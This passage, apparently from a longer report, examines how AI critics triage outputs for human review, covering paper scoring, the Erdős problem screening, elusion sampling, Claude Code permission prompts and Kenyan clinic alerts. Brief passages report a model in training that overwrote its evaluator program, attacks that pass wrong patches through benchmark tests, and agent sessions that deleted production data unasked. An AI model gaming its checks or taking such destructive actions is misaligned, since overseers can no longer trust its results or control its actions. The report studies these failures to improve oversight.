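The manuscript-scoring system AIPR is a critic of that kind. It prompts a language model to read a paper and score its novelty, rigour, applicability, clarity and citations, then combines these into one score out of 100. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) compared the combined scores with the decisions on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference rejected 150, accepted 100 as posters and chose 50 for oral presentations, its highest category.

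With GPT-5.4-mini as the critic, the AUROC for separating rejected from accepted papers was 0.82. The table divides the papers by score into five bands, which are unequal in size because many papers had the same score.

| Band | Papers | Rejected | Oral presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 59 | 90% | 3% |
| Second lowest | 52 | 77% | 4% |
| Middle | 56 | 45% | 16% |
| Second highest | 49 | 35% | 18% |
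| Highest scores | 84 | 18% | 33% |

An editor who read only the lowest band would find 53 of the 150 rejected papers, or 35%, close to the 39% that a perfect ranking would put in a band of that size. The band's rejection rate is 1.8 times the whole sample's (a lift of 1.8), and the maximum is 2 because half of the sample was rejected. ICLR rejected 73% of eligible submissions. Georgantas estimates that 96% of the lowest band would be rejects at that rate, but the lift would then be only 1.3.

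Even with a precision of 96%, automatically rejecting the lowest band would have lost 6 of the 150 accepted papers in the sample, including two oral presentations. If the same 4% applied to the roughly 3,760 papers that ICLR accepted, about 150 would be lost. A low place in a reading queue would do those papers very little harm, provided that someone still read them.

Which papers fell in the lowest band also depended on the model. Georgantas rescored 100 of the papers with the larger GPT-5.4. Only 59% of the papers in the smaller model's lowest band were also in the larger model's lowest fifth, even though the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.81. With automatic rejection, the outcome for many papers would therefore depend on the choice of model.

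A cut-off fixed in advance did badly too. The larger model had an AUROC of 0.87, but nearly all of its scores were above 60. Treating 60 as the pass mark gave a balanced accuracy of 51%, about the same as guessing. The scores ranked outputs well, but they needed a better cut-off before anyone could use them as a gate.

Georgantas claims only that low scores can direct human attention to weak papers, and advises against using high scores to skip review. The critic can't run experiments or rederive proofs, and it gave a score of 77 to a well-written paper that reviewers rejected for lack of novelty. Among accepted papers, its scores were almost unrelated to the reviewers' ratings. Some strong papers scored lower because of real flaws that human reviewers also noticed but forgave.

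Peer review is a noisy standard. Georgantas cites experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, which found that about half of the accepted papers would change if different reviewers repeated the process. The reviewers may therefore have been wrong about some of the six accepted papers in the lowest band. Language models may also have helped write some of the reviews, in which case the scores agree partly with other models rather than with human reviewers.

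Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, and so benefits from a good result. Fixing the main tests in advance and publishing the scores and analysis code reduce the risk of a biased analysis, but no independent group has repeated the work. The ranking ability does not seem to depend much on AIPR itself. GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for AIPR, and the difference could be due to chance. But AIPR's scores varied less when it graded the same paper again, by 0.7 points compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.4.

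The older models Alharbi tested gave similar average scores to accepted and rejected ICLR papers, so they could not have ordered such a queue. Comparing the two experiments suggests that newer models are much better at this, although the prompts and samples differed.

### Screening 700 open problems

A queue can also put the most promising work first. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős and listed as open in an online database (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent wrote answers, and its language model critic passed 212 of them as possibly correct.

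Mathematicians then read these answers. Most were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they narrowed the list with quick judgements, and a smaller group of experts examined what remained. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 divided as follows.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but answered a misread or badly stated problem | 50 | 25% |
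| Correct, but the solution was already published | 8 | 4% |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

If the critic had decided which answers to publish, more than two-thirds of the published answers would have been wrong. It was still useful for choosing which answers the mathematicians should read. They graded about 15 answers for each one that solved the intended problem, compared with about 54 if they had read all 700 and found no other solutions.

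The low success rate was acceptable because experts confirmed every result before anyone announced it. When the critic passed a wrong proof, it took up a mathematician's time, but rejecting a correct one could have lost a solution to an open problem. Feng and colleagues could not have read all 700 answers, so without the critic they would realistically have read a smaller number chosen some other way.

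The reading still took a lot of work. The slowest part was finding out whether a solution had already been published and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Outside experts then reduced the number of new results further. Of the five that remained, two solved a whole problem and three solved part of one. Feng and colleagues judged that none was substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

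The result also doesn't show how often the agent can prove open conjectures. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 successes include solutions found in the literature, and that some of the 700 problems were open only according to the database.

The critic's recall for correct solutions is also unknown, because Feng and colleagues report no grades for the 488 answers it did not pass. It passed 30% of the answers, so its lift was at most 3.3, and only if it passed every correct solution. If it had chosen answers at random, the 63 correct ones among the 200 would imply roughly 150 more among the 488. That many seems unlikely for problems listed as open, but someone would have to read some of those answers to rule it out.

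### The most suspect item may not be the best one to read

The Erdős screening used a critic to find correct proofs, but 50 of the 63 correct ones were of little use to the mathematicians. A better ranking would also have depended on whether each answer addressed the intended problem and was new.

Ranking outputs by probability of error helps reviewers less as generators improve. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of coding agents to make progress in several scientific fields without giving them any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs that would take the two researchers months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. If most of the work is sound, reviewers choosing what to read need to know which results are new and important more than which are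 likely to be wrong.

For faulty work, the most useful item to read may be one that a reviewer can easily fix. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, proposed ranking answers by

$$\frac{\text{probability of error} \times \text{ease of repair} \times \text{harm}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, and half of the answers contained planted errors. With a budget for checking 20% of the answers, reviewers could read 144, so they could find at most 40% of the 360 errors. Ranking the answers by probability of error and ranking them by the full formula both came close to that limit. But the ranking by probability selected about 43 errors that reviewers could correct directly from the source, while the ranking by the full formula selected about 102.

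However, the formula favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and left every exaggerated claim about a finding's scope unread. By the researchers' own ratings, more harm remained in the unread answers than under the simpler ranking. The researchers also set the values for ease of repair themselves and gave no credit for withholding an answer that a reviewer could not repair. Ease of repair matters much less in a workplace where reviewers can stop a wrong answer from going out.

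### Errors that nobody reads

However the critic ranks the outputs, reviewers learn nothing about the ones they don't read. In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, the critic flagged 1,400, and reviewers found 450 errors among them. Because reviewers know only about errors the critic flagged, its recall would appear to be 100% whether the other 8,600 outputs contained 50 errors or 5,000.

A team that uses only these labels to test or retrain its critic will repeat the mistake. The labels show which flags were false alarms, so they can teach the critic to flag less, but they include no errors that the critic passed. User complaints supply only some of those missing examples. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports on Pinterest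 and the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules.

Lawyers face the same problem when software selects documents for a court case. They use the elusion test, which ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* defines as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share among all such documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites two US decisions, from 2018 and 2023, that discuss the test as a way to validate a search.

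In the example, reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 of the 8,600 unflagged outputs and find 6 errors. The calculation takes three steps.

1. The error rate in the sample is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%.
2. At that rate, the unflagged pile contains about $0.006 \times 8{,}600 = 52$ errors.
3. The critic's recall is about $450/(450+52)$, or 90%.

The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only six errors. The table shows how the 95% range changes with sample size.

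| Unflagged outputs read | Errors found | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 43 (1 to 237) | 91% (66% to almost 100%) |
| 1,000 | 6 | 52 (19 to 112) | 90% (80% to 96%) |
| 3,000 | 18 | 52 (31 to 81) | 90% (85% to 94%) |

A sample of 200 can show that a critic hasn't failed completely, but it can't distinguish a good critic from a mediocre one. At the costs used earlier (1 per review and 50 per missed error), a sample of 1,000 costs 1,000 to review and prevents harm worth 300. The larger sample is worth reviewing mainly for what it shows about the critic, so a team might do it after changing the critic or the generator rather than for every batch.

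Sampling the whole collection would require reading even more. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that estimating recall from a simple random sample can require about 385 relevant items, which means reading 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. In the example, where 5% of outputs are faulty, reviewers would have to read 7,700. The sample of unflagged outputs can be smaller because reviewers have already read everything the critic flagged. If they have read only the top of the flagged pile, they also need a random sample of the rest.

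The estimate also assumes that reviewers label both piles correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents people have already reviewed as well as the discarded ones. Labeling mistakes distort the estimate most where errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly called 0.5% of sound outputs faulty, they would report about 11 errors in the sample of 1,000 instead of 6. Estimated misses would rise from 52 to 95, and estimated recall would fall from 90% to 83%.

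### Sampling where misses are likely

A team can get a better estimate from the same number of readings by using the critic's scores to choose the sample. Pinterest is more likely to sample content with a higher risk score or more views, but every item has some chance of selection. It then weights each sampled item by one divided by that chance, so heavily sampled groups don't distort the estimate.

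For example, a team could divide the 8,600 unflagged outputs into the 1,600 with the highest scores and the other 7,000, and read 500 from each. Each output from the first group stands for 3.2 outputs, and each from the second stands for 14. If reviewers find 12 errors in the first sample and one in the second, the estimate is

$$12 \times 3.2 + 1 \times 14 \approx 52$$

If 40 of the 50 real misses are in the first group, this method's estimate is typically off by about 15 errors, compared with 19 for a simple random sample of 1,000. If the critic ranks outputs poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because every output has a known chance of selection. Reading only the 1,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores would give no information about errors in the outputs with lower scores.

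The same method can test the common practice of sending people only the items on which two critics disagree. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark's tasks. Two rounds of checking by language models produced the same label for 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the 107 disagreements. Reviewers who could not see the earlier labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks and changed two labels. Both changes came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25, so each represents about six tasks. This gives an estimated 12 or so wrong labels, or 0.85% of the 1,400.

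The true number could still be higher than 12. The reviewers found no errors in the other 65 tasks they checked, but those came from a pool of 1,251. If they had been a simple random sample of that pool, it could still plausibly contain as many as 56 wrong labels. The paper also warns that 0.85% is not an upper limit.

A first audit can also show which records to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked 650 labels that a Qwen model had given to LinkedIn records and found 73 misses and 14 false alarms. Its method estimated that misses caused about 91% of the bias in the final statistics, so it directed the next round of checking to unflagged records. In a simulated dataset with 16 misses and 106 false alarms among 1,500 audited records, the method directed the next round to flagged records.

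## How reliable are the people and tools that receive flagged items?

In one large test, people who reviewed an agent's commands one at a time approved six of every seven dangerous ones. Most of the calculations so far, however, assumed that reviewers recognise the fault in every faulty item they read.

### Approving commands one at a time

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's critic.

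| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. If a tester had also reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have caught only 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, as two critics often do.

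At the costs used earlier, a reviewer who catches fewer than 22% of faults isn't worth consulting, and these testers fell well below that.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly are probably more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would make the effect of fatigue look larger than it is.

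Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and many have arranged to see fewer of them. By June 2026, 48% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed all or nearly all shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A policy requiring a person to approve every action can therefore provide much less review than it appears to.

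### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

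This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order so that auto mode had the higher rate. Because a model did the grading, some of the gap could also come from errors it shares with auto mode's critic.

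Anthropic sells the product that did well in both studies. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and less sense of which commands were unusual. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Blocking too much could inflate the share of dangerous commands caught, but auto mode's low false-alarm rate on real traffic in March makes that an unlikely explanation for the 89%. People might catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work, but they would have to catch about six times as many to match auto mode.

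### Reading fifty flags instead of ten thousand prompts

The testers' task was very different from triage. In the earlier example with 10 dangerous actions among 10,000, a person who approves every action sees one dangerous action per thousand. If auto mode's critic sent the actions it flagged to that person instead of blocking them, the person would read about 48 actions, eight of them dangerous. They could spend far longer on each and would have reason to expect trouble. They would not see the two dangerous actions that the critic missed.

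Anthropic did not test how reliably people check flagged items. Its usage data suggest that people pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they found an error.

Careful review takes time even for experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments that people and language models had made on 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. They spent an average of about nine and a half minutes on each comment, deciding whether it was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), 60.0% of GPT-5.2's comments met all three criteria, compared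 with 48.2% of those in the top-rated human review, although the model's individual criticisms were less often correct. This is further evidence that peer review is a noisy standard.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on how people respond to a critic's flags comes from medicine. Vyonne Njeri, who sees patients at a clinic in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. Her computer showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

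The alert came from AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a year's internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o checks the notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment in the background. A green tick means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. Red opens a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

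*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. For the others, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits.

| | First month | After active coaching began |
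|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors with the tool | 6% fewer, could be chance | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors with the tool | 4% fewer, could be chance | 13% fewer |
| Visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, with the tool | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| The same, with alerts hidden | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. The published figures imply that roughly 49% of visits still had a treatment error, down from roughly 57%.

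### What it took to get alerts read

At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so clinicians were either not reading them or not acting on them.

Some causes were technical. Alerts arrived slowly when many clinics used the tool at once, until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so warnings about the prescription came too late. In early tests, the model also raised red alerts over missing patient history that the clinics had no time to collect, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

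A respected colleague at each clinic also coached clinicians every week, and managers discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda measured how often each clinician left red alerts unresolved and told them how they compared with their peers. Many were surprised by their rank. The least responsive tenth of clinicians still didn't improve.

Only clinicians with the tool received this coaching, which may have reduced errors independently of the alerts. The doctors judged written records, not the visits themselves, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better documentation. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

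OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The tool did not clearly improve patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

### The trial without coaching

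Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an almost identical version of the tool in a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The trial added no incentives or rules to make clinicians follow the alerts. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data fit anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

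Failures were too rare for a trial of this size to settle the question. One of the researchers told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Clinicians with the tool did record better diagnoses and treatment plans in the 2,000 visits that a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them.

| | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
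|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or definitely unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 42 alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, so at least 674 of the unjustified responses were to alerts without that problem, and better advice could have prevented few of the 716.

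A critic's recall is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a team will fix. If a critic flags 90% of errors and reviewers fully correct only a fifth of those, 18% of errors get fixed. If the same critic blocked outputs instead, it would stop all 90%, along with the correct work it flags. Teams can measure the share of flagged errors their reviewers catch as Anthropic did, by slipping harmless copies of known faults into the queue and counting how many of them the reviewers catch.

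### What a green tick leaves out

Korom and colleagues compared the colour of the last alert in each visit with the doctors' ratings. The figures cover both groups of clinicians, including those who could not see the alerts.

| Last alert | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in the tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

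The colours sorted diagnoses and treatments into useful groups, so they could have helped a supervisor decide which visits to review. They gave no useful information about whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. Even for treatment, a third of the visits with a green tick contained an error, so anyone who took green to mean that no further checking was needed would have missed those errors.

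Penda had added the tick because, without it, clinicians paused in case an alert was still coming. But a sign that the check has finished can easily look like a sign that the work is correct. OpenAI's researchers saw the same risk in a clean code review. The table can't show whether the tick made clinicians less careful, because it combines clinicians who saw the tick with those who didn't.

The doctors' ratings are also an uncertain standard. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The OpenAI models GPT-4.1 and o3 agreed with the doctors at least as well as the doctors agreed with each other. Some of the errors doctors found in visits with a green tick are therefore matters of opinion, as are some of the "correct" ratings they gave to visits with a red alert.

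### Wrong flags and over-reliance

A reviewer can also trust a critic too much. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. In 115 of them, the model gave potentially harmful advice, most often an inappropriate medicine. The clinician seemed to follow that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in another 42, or 58% of the 115. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

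Good advice had less effect than bad advice. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the consultations. More than a third of the records contained a safety problem before the clinician asked for advice, and the advice helped remove or reduce the risk in only about a fifth of those. This was a review of past records with no comparison group, so some clinicians may have planned the harmful treatment anyway. It still suggests that people who ignore most advice can act on bad advice.

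In the randomised trial, 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a trial of this size could miss a rare harm.

Clinicians' own skills seemed to improve in the 2025 study, though over-reliance on the tool might also weaken them. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and barely changed among the others. Those with the tool had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. Ten weeks is too short to show whether the improvement lasts.

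Reviewers need to take particular care with objections that are hard to check and often wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on research papers without planted errors and had a panel judge their objections. Across the leading systems, the panel judged 3% of objections about general issues to be clearly false, compared with 30% of objections to the mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. An editor who gave every flag the same weight would waste a lot of time on the mathematical objections, or demand changes to equations that were already correct.

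A critique can also narrow what a person looks for. A small feasibility study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors focus on. Similarly, people who worked with CriticGPT removed many of its false alarms but found few bugs it had missed. Asking reviewers to form their own view before they read the critique might help, but triage would then save less time.

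### Faulty programs that pass their tests

An external check doesn't get tired or defer to a critic, but it detects only what it measures. In the retry experiments, for example, a program that mishandled decimals passed tests that used only whole numbers.

Gupta and Joshi collected several measurements of how often tests accept faulty programs. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. When researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong, so the larger set also rejected some correct programs. Expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' scores by up to 19% to 29%.

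Tests are weaker still against someone trying to get past them. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software issues, each with tests that decide whether a patch has fixed it. An automated attacker that could revise its attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and it needed only one attempt on 18.4%. A coding agent that keeps editing until the tests pass could end up with a wrong patch in a similar way, even if nobody intends it to cheat.

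Having a language model write more tests doesn't reliably close the gaps in a test suite. In one experiment, 62% of the tests that models wrote for this purpose were defective and rejected the reference solution, which turns misses into false alarms. Targeted repairs can be cheap, however. One automated system that ran each proposed repair before accepting it fixed nine of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

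The generator must also be unable to change the check, however good the tests are. In one training experiment, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it exploited this in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its kernel, the small program that does the checking, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

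A small slip can change a statement's meaning. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and subtraction never goes below it, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore true for integers but false for Lean's natural numbers, where it has no correct proof. A mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove. A claim about every natural number below 0 covers no cases, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them.

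Such mistakes are common even in the collections researchers use to compare models. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them confirmed by a mechanical proof. Some statements were empty in the way just described, which makes a model look better than it is, and others were impossible to prove, which makes it look worse.

The larger obstacle is usually the work required. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that translating research mathematics into a formal language can take months or years of expert work, even with AI assistance. In their less laborious alternative, a language model rewrites a proof as short blocks in ordinary language, each with its assumptions, conclusion and reasoning. A critic then checks the blocks one at a time.

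In one proof, an earlier step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as proof that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The critic caught the mistake because the later step had to state exactly which result it relied on.

This method found more errors than an ordinary critic at the same precision, on both competition problems and research papers. Running it several times and rejecting a proof if any run flagged an error increased recall further but lowered precision. The method is still a critic, though, and the rewritten proof may differ from the original.

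Some fields have no practical proof checker. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on one problem in economic theory using three methods. When a second model tried to refute its results, the pair caught three of their own false claims. The most polished-looking output came from a single pass with no second model and no numerical check. This is only one example, but it suggests that a reviewer should not use polish to decide what to skip.

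### Deciding what deserves an expensive check

If a check uses few resources, a team should run it on every output and doesn't need a critic to choose which ones to check. Ordinary software tests often use fewer resources than the critic.

When checking is slow, using a critic to choose what to check can save most of the time. Suppose a project contains 200 lemmas, 20 of them with faulty proofs, and an expert needs 20 hours to formalise each one, or 4,000 hours in total. A critic with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 36 lemmas, including 18 of the faulty ones, and checking those would take 720 hours. Checking 36 lemmas chosen at random would take just as long but find only about four of the faults. The critic would still miss two faulty proofs among the 164 unchecked lemmas, so if the result has to be certain, the expert must spend the full 4,000 hours.

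Gupta and Joshi describe a similar benefit in training. A model's training could collapse when it learned from its own most common answers instead of known solutions. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented this if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

How much the critic's opinion matters after a check has run depends on what the check can miss. Suppose, in the earlier example with 5% faulty outputs, that the check never rejects correct work and that its misses are unrelated to the critic's.

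| Critic's verdict | Chance of a fault before the check | After passing tests that miss 15% of faults | After passing a check that misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Passed | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0% |

When tests are imperfect, a flagged program that passes them is still about 75 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one, so it may be worth reading. When a check is sound and complete, the critic's objection gives no reason to doubt work that passes. For example, if Lean accepts a proof, a critic that calls the third step invalid is wrong, even if its explanation is convincing.

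Even when a proof passes the formal checker, a critic can be right that the formal statement isn't the intended theorem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that had a model translate answers into Lean and then prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Once a proof has passed, a critic or an expert is therefore most useful for comparing the formal statement with the original problem.
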